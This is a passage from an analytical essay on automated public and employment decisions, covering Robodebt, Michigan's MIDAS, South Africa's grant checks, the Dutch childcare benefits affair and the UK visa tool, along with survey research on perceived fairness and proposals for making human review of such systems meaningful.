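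None of these checks would recover a fact that never came up in the interview. In the pilot, about 12 of the 37 minutes that the policy tool saved caseworkers came from interview preparation. If the tool omits that militias control the police in the applicant's district, the interviewer may not ask about them. The transcript will then be incomplete too, and even a perfect summary of it will not reveal the gap. Tuckett found that interviewers were already failing to explore important facts, and many blamed time limits, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the tool or the time limits had caused an omission.

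The same inspection shows that the right answer can remain uncertain even after a decision. In 2025, a Home Office casework team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence and so were likely to be incorrect. Any errors favoured the claimants. But evidence may be missing only because the interviewer stopped asking questions once he believed the claimant, so the gaps don't prove that the claimant was safe at home.

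### Employers who automate without realising it

Home Office ministers know that their caseworkers use the tools and insist that a human decides, but some employers seem not to know that they are using software to make decisions. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke to 30 employers about AI in recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to a summary on the legal website Chambers, it concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions. Such decisions require safeguards that the regulator mostly did not find. The summary describes the main problem as employers not realising that they are making automated decisions.

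At a hypothetical company, software scores the answers of 2,000 applicants for 20 jobs and rejects 1,900 of them. Two recruiters then interview the remaining 100 and debate at length whom to hire. Nobody considered the other 1,900, and losing the chance of a job is plausibly a significant effect. The legal test applies to the decision about each applicant, so the recruiters' work on the shortlist does not count as human involvement in the rejections.

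An employer in this position can either accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards in Article 22C, or redesign the process so that every case, including the 1,900, has meaningful human involvement. The regulator also found that many employers' data protection impact assessments, which are supposed to identify such risks beforehand, lacked the detail the law requires.

Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, and the regulator said only that the practice was "likely". It also studied how companies organise recruitment, not whether they hired the right people. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, just as a court doesn't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

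The company's override figures could make its oversight look better than it is. If the two recruiters reject 40 of the 50 candidates the software shortlisted, an auditor might conclude that they are sceptical and keep the software in check. But they would have overridden none of its decisions on the 1,900 files that never reached them.

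## Public systems that wronged people

An official inquiry can usually learn more about a failed system than an outside researcher can. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme, a programme for recovering supposed welfare debts, received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Such records make it possible to trace a rule from the officials who proposed it to the people who got the bills. Courts and inquiries have also examined systems in Michigan, South Africa and the Netherlands, but much less is known about the British visa tool.

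### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

In Australia, a person's entitlement to income support depends on what she earned in each fortnight. If she earned nothing in March, she can get support for March even if she earned a lot in October. But the tax office relies on employers for earnings data, and they may report only a total for the tax year.

Officials had compared the two sets of figures for years. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), they used to pick about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

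In 2015 the government approved a plan to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years with as little staff involvement as possible. This was about 14 times as many as officials had been reviewing. The government expected the package containing the plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The online system launched fully in September 2016. People received an automated request to go online and explain the discrepancy. If someone did not respond, could not explain it or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

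Under a simplified benefit rule, a hypothetical shop worker can receive up to A$550 a fortnight. She can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. From July to December she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing until the tax year ends in June, and receives the full benefit. She declares all of this correctly.

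| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | none claimed | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which comes to A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. On that income she would lose half of A$850, or A$425, from her benefit. The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all, and the penalty brings the bill to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing.

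If the employer had reported the dates she worked, the average for July to December would have been A$2,000, and the software would have found no debt. A bill of several thousand dollars could therefore depend on whether an employer gave exact dates, which the tax office did not require. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as social policy scholar Peter Whiteford explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation.

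The shop worker could have avoided the debt by producing her payslips, if the letter reached her and she understood it. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people contacted the agency. Some had moved since they last claimed. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their yearly total, without any warning that the software would average it. The agency had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, yet the debts went back about five years. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

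Compliance officers still existed, but they had instructions to send callers back to the website. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase. The software was not sophisticated, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of it as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules.

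Having an employee review each case would not necessarily have helped. In 2015 the agency also ran a manual version, in which employees handled the cases but still raised debts from the tax data when people failed to respond. An employee who checked the arithmetic on the shop worker's bill would have found it correct, since 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000. The older reviews protected people better because officers could demand pay records and used averaging only as a limited fallback, often with the person's agreement.

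The rule was also unlawful, and officials had been warned about it early. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the statute. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting that the plan would need a change in the law. The version prepared for Cabinet by early March stated that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging.

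### Who answered for Robodebt

Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes named the Ombudsman, the information commissioner's office and the appeals tribunal among the checks that had failed to hinder the Robodebt scheme. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt while the agency went on averaging other people's income. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommended that the agency bring tribunal cases with significant legal issues to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions.

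During a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It had asserted at least A$1.763 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000. Bill Shorten, a later minister, gave almost the same sum in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* but put the number of people at about 526,000. The court's count seems safer because it rests on evidence in the case.

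The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds, and the Federal Court approved an A$112 million settlement, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

It has been harder to hold individuals to account. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate but later did. In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced findings of serious corrupt conduct against two officials. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will face prosecution on the NACC's findings. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive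 summary* explains that key admissions the two officials made to investigators are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and that the remaining evidence was too weak.

The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022, of corruption. It examined only particular events, so its findings do not cover the whole scheme. By June 2024, separate disciplinary inquiries had found that seven public servants had breached their code of conduct, and seven more cases were still open, according to the Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*.

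In 2017 the agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. She called the decision not to seek criminal charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

### Michigan's accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with its MIDAS system, but treated the result as fraud. In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court case, claimants alleged that the software spread a person's earnings over a three-month quarter and marked her as a fraud if she had reported no income for some of those weeks, even if she had earned nothing in them.

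Someone who worked throughout April, lost her job and honestly claimed benefits in May could therefore appear to have lied. Fraud requires intent to deceive, which a wage record can't prove even when it reveals a discrepancy. Yet failing to answer the agency's questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits.

MIDAS made findings of this kind without human review from October 2013 until August 2015, when the agency was already facing a federal lawsuit. It wrongly accused an estimated 40,000 people. Accusations that a human had reviewed were often wrong too, perhaps because the reviewer had the same wage data, no answer from the claimant, and little else to judge by.

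In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people whose money the agency had seized without a fair process could seek damages under the state constitution. The state agreed to settle for US$20 million later that year.

### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with almost no means of support. It now pays 370 rand a month, less than half the official food poverty line of 855 rand, and the income limit for applicants is 624 rand a month. In April 2022, new regulations limited applications to an online form and in many cases treated the automated result as definitive, according to an article on allAfrica by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. Software checks each applicant's bank account and searches for the applicant in government databases.

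The bank check treats money coming into an account as income. Two lawyers who worked on the court case, writing in Daily Maverick, give the example of an unemployed person whose aunt dies and whose relatives send her money for the funeral. If they send 2,000 rand and she gives all of it to the undertaker, the software rejects her for having more than three times the permitted income, regardless of what the money was for. Loans and money held for someone else who has no account cause the same problem. The database checks can also fail, because an outdated record may list someone as employed long after she lost her job.

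An appeal should correct this, but appeals mostly repeated the same checks. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that the two organisations that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, claim the database checks wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and 99 per cent of appeals failed. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit. But if appeals apply the same test to the same bank statements, nearly all of them would probably fail, however many of the original refusals were wrong.

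The organisations also say that online-only applications exclude about 14 per cent of eligible people, who lack internet access, and that 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants go unpaid each month (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The strict income limit may explain part of that fall, so the drop doesn't measure how many people the software wrongly refused. About eight million people now receive the grant.

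In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found much of this unlawful. According to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), he ruled against the online-only form, the bank checks and the database checks. He also found that the government had stayed within its budget by "reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people". Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, says the Treasury fixed the budget without estimating how many people would qualify, and that the barriers came afterwards. If she is right, the government had a financial reason to leave the errors in place, because correcting them would have meant paying more grants.

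Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury warned expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The judges questioned whether "people without the means to even buy a cellphone" should have to apply online, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough.

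The court reserved judgment. According to a later allAfrica report, it had still not ruled in late November, when the social development department told MPs that it could not finalise its plans for a permanent income support scheme until the court ruled. Nobody has yet been held accountable for the refusals, and Twala's judgment, the only one so far, may be overturned.

By October the Treasury had lowered its estimate. If the ruling stands, between three and 13 million more people could qualify and the yearly cost could rise from about 36 billion rand to 74 billion, according to an allAfrica report on the mini-budget. Much of that increase would presumably come from a larger grant and a higher income limit. The judges could therefore accept that the country can't afford those changes and still hold that the software must not count funeral money as a wage.

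### The Dutch parents and the officials who pursued them

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents were harmed even though officials, and then judges, handled cases after the software did. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and later checked whether they were entitled to it. A risk model scored applications, and staff examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and it later fined the tax authority for unlawful and discriminatory processing.

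The harshest part of the affair was a repayment rule that became known as the all-or-nothing approach. Suppose a family's childcare cost 10,000 euros a year, of which the state paid 9,000 and the parents owed 1,000. If the parents had proof of paying only 600 euros of their share, the tax authority demanded the whole 9,000 euros back rather than a small part of it.

*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, criticised parliament, ministers, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, until October 2019. Under that approach, an official who checked every receipt and added up the payments correctly would have sent the same demand, and a judge would probably have confirmed it.

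It is hard to tell how much of the harm the model caused. Its risk scores helped determine which parents staff examined, but officials also stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents without using a score, because their childcare agency was under suspicion. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of those parents in 2017, and questions from lawyers, journalists and members of parliament gradually exposed the rest.

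Palmiotto, citing a question put in the European Parliament, reports that thousands of families went into debt and that the authorities took more than 1,000 children into care as a result of the accusations. Debt can plausibly break up a family, but we would need a comparison with similar families to know how many of those children would otherwise have stayed at home.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, about two months before a scheduled election. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election and formed the next government. Eligible parents became entitled to at least 30,000 euros each.

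### Visa refusals that might each be correct

The British visa tool is the hardest of these cases to assess. It left the decision on every application to an official. The Home Office maintained that the tool complied with the Equality Act 2010, but no court ruled on that, and no inquiry has counted the people who were refused a visa because of it.

Many of the refusals may have been justified individually. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 applications in each group have a defect serious enough for refusal. Officers examine the first group closely and find 90 of the defects. They skim the second group and find 40. The refusal rates are 9 and 4 per cent, so the first country looks more than twice as risky, although the applications were equally good. If the Home Office uses those rates to update its ratings, it will examine the first country's applicants closely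 again next year.

A careful reviewer would uphold all 90 of those refusals. They are unfair because 60 people from the other country got a visa despite equally serious defects, compared with ten from the first. A reviewer would have to compare the two groups to discover this, but caseworkers see one application at a time.

### When a careful reviewer would have helped

Keeping humans in the loop in Robodebt and MIDAS would have helped in some cases, depending on what those humans could have done.

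| System | Human role in the individual case | Main fault | What a careful reviewer could have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Almost none online | Averages treated as actual earnings | Many false debts, if free to seek pay records |
| MIDAS | Often none | Discrepancies treated as fraud | Many accusations, if able to question the claimant |
| South African grant | Little, even on appeal | Deposits treated as income | Misread deposits, if allowed to hear an explanation |
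| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials examined flagged parents | Full repayment for partial faults | Factual errors, but not the size of the demand |
| British visa tool | An officer decided each application | Scrutiny depended on nationality | Very little from a single file |

A reviewer would probably have done the most good in South Africa, because the error there is factual, the applicant knows the answer, and a five-minute conversation might settle it. But the reviewer would need the authority to accept her explanation. If any deposit above the limit still disqualified an applicant under the regulations, a sympathetic official would have to refuse the woman with the funeral money too.

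When the rule itself is unlawful, human oversight needs someone who can question the rule. In Australia, the department's lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began, but their warning never reached Cabinet. In the Netherlands, judges could have questioned the all-or-nothing approach but agreed with it for years. Having a competent person in the right position is therefore not enough, although without one an unlawful rule could last even longer.

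Four of the five systems also made people disprove an accusation or an assumption. Australians had to find old payslips, Michigan's claimants had to answer a questionnaire that many never saw, and Dutch parents had to document every payment. South African applicants had to counter the evidence of a bank statement, often without a chance to explain it. Based on the sequence of events in the records, I think this burden of proof did as much damage as the automation, because the agencies could treat silence or a missing receipt as proof.

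Automation then made it easy to do this to hundreds of thousands of people, whereas manual reviews had been limited to 20,000 a year.

The agencies also had little reason to look for errors that saved them money. Robodebt's designers had promised savings that depended on keeping staff out of the process, and South Africa's grant had a fixed budget. None of these systems required advanced AI, and a spreadsheet could have done the shop worker's calculation.

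### The systems that nobody investigates

Inquiries examine systems that have already failed badly. If a country runs 200 automated systems and three end in scandal, the other 197 might work well or might have faults that nobody has noticed. The three reports can't show which is true, and they give no error rate for automated decisions in general. A royal commission is unlikely ever to examine Norway's automated residence permits, because people who receive a permit in minutes have no reason to sue.

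The selection also over-represents certain kinds of mistake. A demand for money leaves a letter and a bank record, and thousands of people with the same letter can bring a class action, whereas someone who gives up on an online form leaves almost no trace. Recipients rarely go to court because they were overpaid, so a system that erred as often in claimants' favour as against them could look as if it erred only against them.

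The 433,000 Australians faced debts with no proper legal basis, but some of them may have owed something under a correct calculation, so the number of victims is not an error rate. The court did not need to work out how many owed money, since the government had no right to demand it on that evidence.

Case reports contain even less information about the human process that the software replaced. Of the five cases, only MIDAS has figures for both the software and the human process, and those figures aren't fully comparable. In Australia, officials had already reviewed roughly 60,000 files by hand for the first three years that Robodebt covered. The Royal Commission's overview gives no error rate for those reviews, some of which may also have led to wrong debts.

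## Surveys of people judged by machines

Lawsuits and inquiries record what a system did to people, but rarely whether those people would have minded less if a human had done it. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking volunteers to read about a decision and imagine how it would feel. The volunteers' answers depend on whether the decision went well for the person, whether anyone explained it, whether the person got a hearing, and whether a human or a machine decided. Adding a human reviewer might change all four of these or only who decides.

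### Reduced to a percentage

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city. Each read 15 invented cases in which a computer turned someone down for a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, bumped them off an overbooked flight, or froze their bank account. Participants thought aloud while rating how fair each decision was.

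Some participants disliked the automation itself. One said sarcastically that being refused a promotion by a computer "really makes you feel like a valued employee", and another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". The participant quoted in the paper's title objected instead that the decision relied on a statistic and took no account of the man's actual ability. This complaint about individual judgment could apply equally to a manager who relied on the same statistic. Since a computer made every decision in the study, the interviews can't show whether participants would have judged a manager less harshly.

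Other participants had few objections. One accepted that a man with existing debts should not get a loan because he had already "proven not to be able to pay it back". People tended to accept a decision more readily when the applicant could have acted differently than when it rested on gender or place of birth. One participant struggled to apply the idea of fairness to a computer because they thought it only does what someone tells it to do.

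Binns and colleagues also tested four kinds of explanation online. One told a driver how much each factor would have to change for her to get cheaper insurance, which is close to what the EU's Court of Justice later suggested for credit scores. Another described a similar past customer who later had an accident. When 65 people compared all four kinds for the same decision, they consistently rated the past-customer explanation as less fair than the one about what would have to change, understandably, since the past customer's accident was not the driver's fault.

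But another 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and for them the kind made hardly any difference. Benefit claimants are usually in the same position, because they get one letter and have nothing to compare it with. Understanding a decision was also only moderately correlated with thinking the process fair (0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Thinking the person deserved the outcome was more strongly correlated with it (0.69).

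### The same news from a manager and an algorithm

The online questionnaires in that study didn't measure respect, because people in early tests found questions about it hard to apply to a computer. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues asked about respect directly in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022). They asked 446 North American workers to imagine being employees of a fictional company and read up to three short stories each, about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion or dismissal. In each story, either a manager or an "AI algorithm" analysed the same data about the worker and then gave good or bad news.

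The workers rated from 1 to 5 how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them, and how much it had treated them like an object or a machine.

| | Respectful treatment | Treatment as an object |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, good news | 3.88 | 2.53 |
| Algorithm, good news | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| Manager, bad news | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| Algorithm, bad news | 2.92 | 3.62 |

Workers felt more respected by the manager than by the algorithm when the news was good, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant when the news was bad. This poses a problem for the view that human decisions show respect, because laws on human review are mainly meant to protect people who get bad news. Workers also felt more respected by an algorithm that gave them good news than by a manager who gave them bad news.

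In the second column, by contrast, workers felt more like an object when an algorithm favoured them than when a manager turned them down. So the outcome can't fully explain the feeling, which apparently can occur even when someone gets a bonus. People also feel more like an object when they imagine an AI, rather than a health professional, making a diagnosis or allocating a kidney, whether the outcome is good or bad.

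The workers' written comments suggest that they didn't object to the use of data in itself. They most often praised managers for basing the decision on relevant data, and one worker approved of a manager's decision for being "data driven". Comments on managers also depended heavily on whether the decision was good news for the worker. One worker called a manager's decision unfair "because I deserved the job". Bankins and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the themes in comments on managers were favourable when the news was good, compared with 40 per cent when it was bad.

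### Hearings before a robot judge

According to some of the dignity arguments, a person must get a hearing. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested how much a hearing matters to the public. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was denied bail on a drugs charge, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The story described the judge, whether human or algorithm, as highly competent.

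On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on average when an algorithm decided. This gap did not differ significantly between the camera and the manslaughter sentence, although one might expect people to care much more about a human judge when the decision involves blame. (The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.)

The researchers then repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. In some versions John had a hearing. If the judge was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The average fairness ratings, worked out from the published regression, were:

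| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Holding a hearing raised the algorithm's rating by about 0.2 points, so people gave some weight to a hearing before a machine. It raised the human judge's rating slightly more, so the gap between the two did not narrow. An algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower than a human judge who didn't.

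Making the decision easy to understand helped about as much as a hearing. In these versions, anyone could follow the reasoning on a flowchart and see how much each factor had counted. The two improvements added about 0.29 and 0.30 points on average, which together match the algorithm's overall disadvantage of 0.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that an algorithm offering both could seem as fair as a human judge offering neither. That may well be useful to a court that can't afford hearings before human judges, though people would presumably still prefer those hearings where a court can afford them.

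To find out why people preferred the human judge, the researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge seemed, whether the judge had understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt he had a good opportunity to make his case. They estimated that doubts about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, doubts about thoroughness for 27 per cent, doubts about the judge's understanding for 12 per cent, and doubts about John's opportunity to speak for only 2 per cent. Participants evidently doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though they had been told it was accurate. These percentages depend on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm, because the researchers randomly assigned a judge to each participant but couldn't randomly assign what participants believed about the judge.

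### What changes when a human has the final say

In the bail experiment, either a human or an algorithm decided alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments, 7,651 people assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Overall, they rated a judge who consulted an algorithm as fair as a judge who decided alone.

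The researchers also varied the judge's review, which was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to NJB's seminar notice *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Even minimal scrutiny removed the fairness gap.

If this result also holds for welfare offices, which the experiments didn't test, the public might think a process in which a clerk approves 300 refusals a day is as fair as one in which she decides every claim herself. Her approval would reliably change only who formally decides. She would rarely change an outcome, explain a score or listen to anyone. Chen and colleagues (2026) call this risk "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight may make a flawed automated process look legitimate.

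Participants may sincerely care that a human has the last word, however briefly that human looks at the case. That would be reasonable on the strong view of dignity, so their answers need not mean that they are easily fooled. Or they may have assumed that any judge with final authority would notice a serious mistake. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that assumption.

A human reviewer closed the gap among White and conservative participants, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Perhaps Black liberals had more reason to expect that a biased recommendation would survive the review. An agency that looked only at the average might wrongly assume that human review reassures the people most worried about discrimination.

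### People who really lost something

All of these participants were rating what happened to invented people, with nothing at stake and no chance to appeal. Some had been through similar decisions themselves. Of the 19 people whom Binns and colleagues interviewed, eight had had a bank account frozen and six had applied for a loan. But a participant who reads about a loss of 800 dollars may care a good deal about who made the decision, and might care mostly about getting the money back if the loss were real.

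Complaints and lawsuits give some idea of what affected people object to. The French Uber drivers complained after losing access to their work. *Fair governance with humans and machines* mentions employees who challenged an algorithm that their employer had used to rate them and end their contracts, arguing that it unfairly deprived them of their constitutional rights. These people had a lot at stake, but those who sue are not typical, and their claims have to fit the law. For example, a driver who felt humiliated by a message from a machine would still have had good reason to complain about the lack of human review.

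Interviewing asylum seekers or benefit claimants would be more informative, but some, like asylum seekers in Britain, may not know that AI was used. Someone who doesn't know that software summarised her interview can't tell a researcher whether she minds. If the researcher tells her first, her answer will partly be a reaction to the secrecy. Those who do know have often found out because something went wrong, which makes it hard to separate their opinion of the machine from their reaction to the mistake.

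A better study would survey people before and after the decision. A researcher could ask 1,000 claimants what they thought of the process while they were waiting, tell them truthfully how the agency would decide, and ask them again after the result. Comparing people who got the same result would help separate the effect of the decision-maker from the effect of the outcome.

### A moral wrong or only distrust

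One reading of these results is that people are noticing a real moral problem. Workers felt more like objects when an algorithm decided, even if it decided in their favour, which is roughly what we would expect if the dignity arguments were right. Doubts about accuracy also did not explain most of the fairness gap in the bail experiment. On this view, the feeling is evidence of a wrong, just as widespread resentment of a practice is often a sign that something is wrong with it.

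The other reading is that people don't trust machines yet. They doubted the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness, but better software and a good record could ease those doubts. They were also satisfied by a reviewer who did very little. And the workers were rating an algorithm on questions designed for human relationships. Someone who agrees that an algorithm treated her "as if I were an object" may mean that it demeaned her, or only that it has no concept of a person.

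Distrust seems the better explanation of the fairness ratings but a weaker one of the feeling of being an object. If distrust is the main cause, the gap should shrink as people get used to capable AI. The bail experiment dates from March 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot that could hold a conversation. The gap still appeared in the experiments published in 2026, so familiarity has evidently not removed it. But nobody in these studies answered the same questions twice, several years apart, so the studies can't show whether the gap is shrinking.

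How people feel about a decision does not prove whether they were wronged, even if the feeling lasts. Suppose an official signs a refusal without opening the file and adds a kind note. The claimant may feel respected, but only because she doesn't know what happened. Another official spends two hours on a case but sends a curt message, and that claimant feels treated like a number. A survey would record the first decision as the more dignified one.

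Governments have practical reasons to care about these feelings, whatever causes them. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research finding that people's views of whether a procedure is fair affect whether they see government action as legitimate and comply with the law. But an agency that wanted only compliance could apparently get much of it by using a reviewer who barely looks at the file.

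## Ways to make human review effective

A rule requiring human review may help an agency's reputation more than the people it makes decisions about, if a reviewer who barely looks at the file can make the process seem fair. Green thinks this happens often. Of the 41 oversight policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

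Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions have no effect in the many offices where an official already signs off on each decision. Policies that stress discretion depend on officials overriding software well, but Green reads the evidence as showing that they mostly don't. Policies on "meaningful" input call for a reviewer who can disagree with the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Many judges and police officers can already disagree with the systems they use, but in London, officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

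Green also objects that the promise of review makes bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify changing them. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided asking whether COMPAS was good enough.

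The promise of human review also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the people who chose such a system more responsible than the officers, though he doesn't excuse the officers.

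### Justifying a system before using it

Green would shift most of the scrutiny to before an agency adopts a system. The agency would first publish a written justification for using it. Some uses would be ruled out no matter how accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would have to say how much discretion the decision needs and how much the software can be trusted, given the stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
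|---|---|---|
| Software not trustworthy | Humans, with software only if tests show a benefit | Humans alone |
| Software trustworthy | Mostly or only software | Humans, with software only if tests show a benefit |

The yearly pension increase belongs in the bottom left. An asylum claim belongs on the right, and would stay there however much the software improved.

An agency that wants people and software to work together must test them together. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring after launch. A fraud model that is right 90 per cent of the time on its own would fail these tests if caseworkers made worse decisions with it than without it.

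Elected representatives or the public would then approve or reject the plan. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology and to publish reports on it before a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and must respond to them.

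Approval by politicians is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Australian government approved the package containing Robodebt, and the Dutch childcare benefits inquiry criticised parliament, among other bodies. Green could fairly answer that the papers for the Australian Cabinet did not mention averaging, and that a welfare lawyer reading a public report might have spotted it within a week. But openness won't help much if most voters are happy for the state to be harsh with people on benefits.

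### What would count against the critique

Green treats how much oversight could improve as an open empirical question. The critique would weaken if agencies regularly tested their reviewers and found that they corrected more errors than they introduced. He concedes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. One office doesn't refute a claim about what people can do reliably, but ten such offices with ordinary staff and workloads would come close to refuting it.

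He still expects limits, partly because of a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The problem applies less where the reviewer has evidence that the software lacks, as the Allegheny call workers did.

The claim about legitimacy needs different evidence. Green's cases show that officials cite human review when defending a system, but not that they would have dropped the system without it. A test could compare how councillors vote on the same proposal with and without a promise of review. Chen and colleagues found that even minimal scrutiny by a judge closed the fairness gap, which suggests that Green would be right at least about the public.

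His last argument is that perfect reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose. No experiment could settle this, because the disagreement is about what the state should do at all. Someone who thinks police should never scan faces in a crowd won't be reassured to hear that officers catch all the false matches.

### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS agrees with much of this, including the call for public evaluation before deployment, but still thinks that organisations can improve review. Its 2025 report borrows four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the freedom to act on her view, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she actually wants to protect the people affected. In May 2026 the regulator followed up with the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which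 EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Ticking every box would not prove that an institution complies with the law. For the housing claimant's caseworker, the two documents come to roughly this:

- **Information.** She sees a plain-language account of the reasoning and a confidence score, and can trace the decision to the records behind it.
- **Competence.** She knows the field, and her training includes cases in which the system failed. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.
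- **Time.** She has a maximum number of cases per shift and no other duties while reviewing.
- **Authority.** Her job description says that she may override the system. She can also halt all of it if she suspects a general fault.
- **Freedom from penalty.** Nobody punishes her for disagreeing, including when the system later turns out to have been right.

These conditions depend on one another, as Poland's experience suggests. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Training alone would not have helped advisers whose managers forbade changes.

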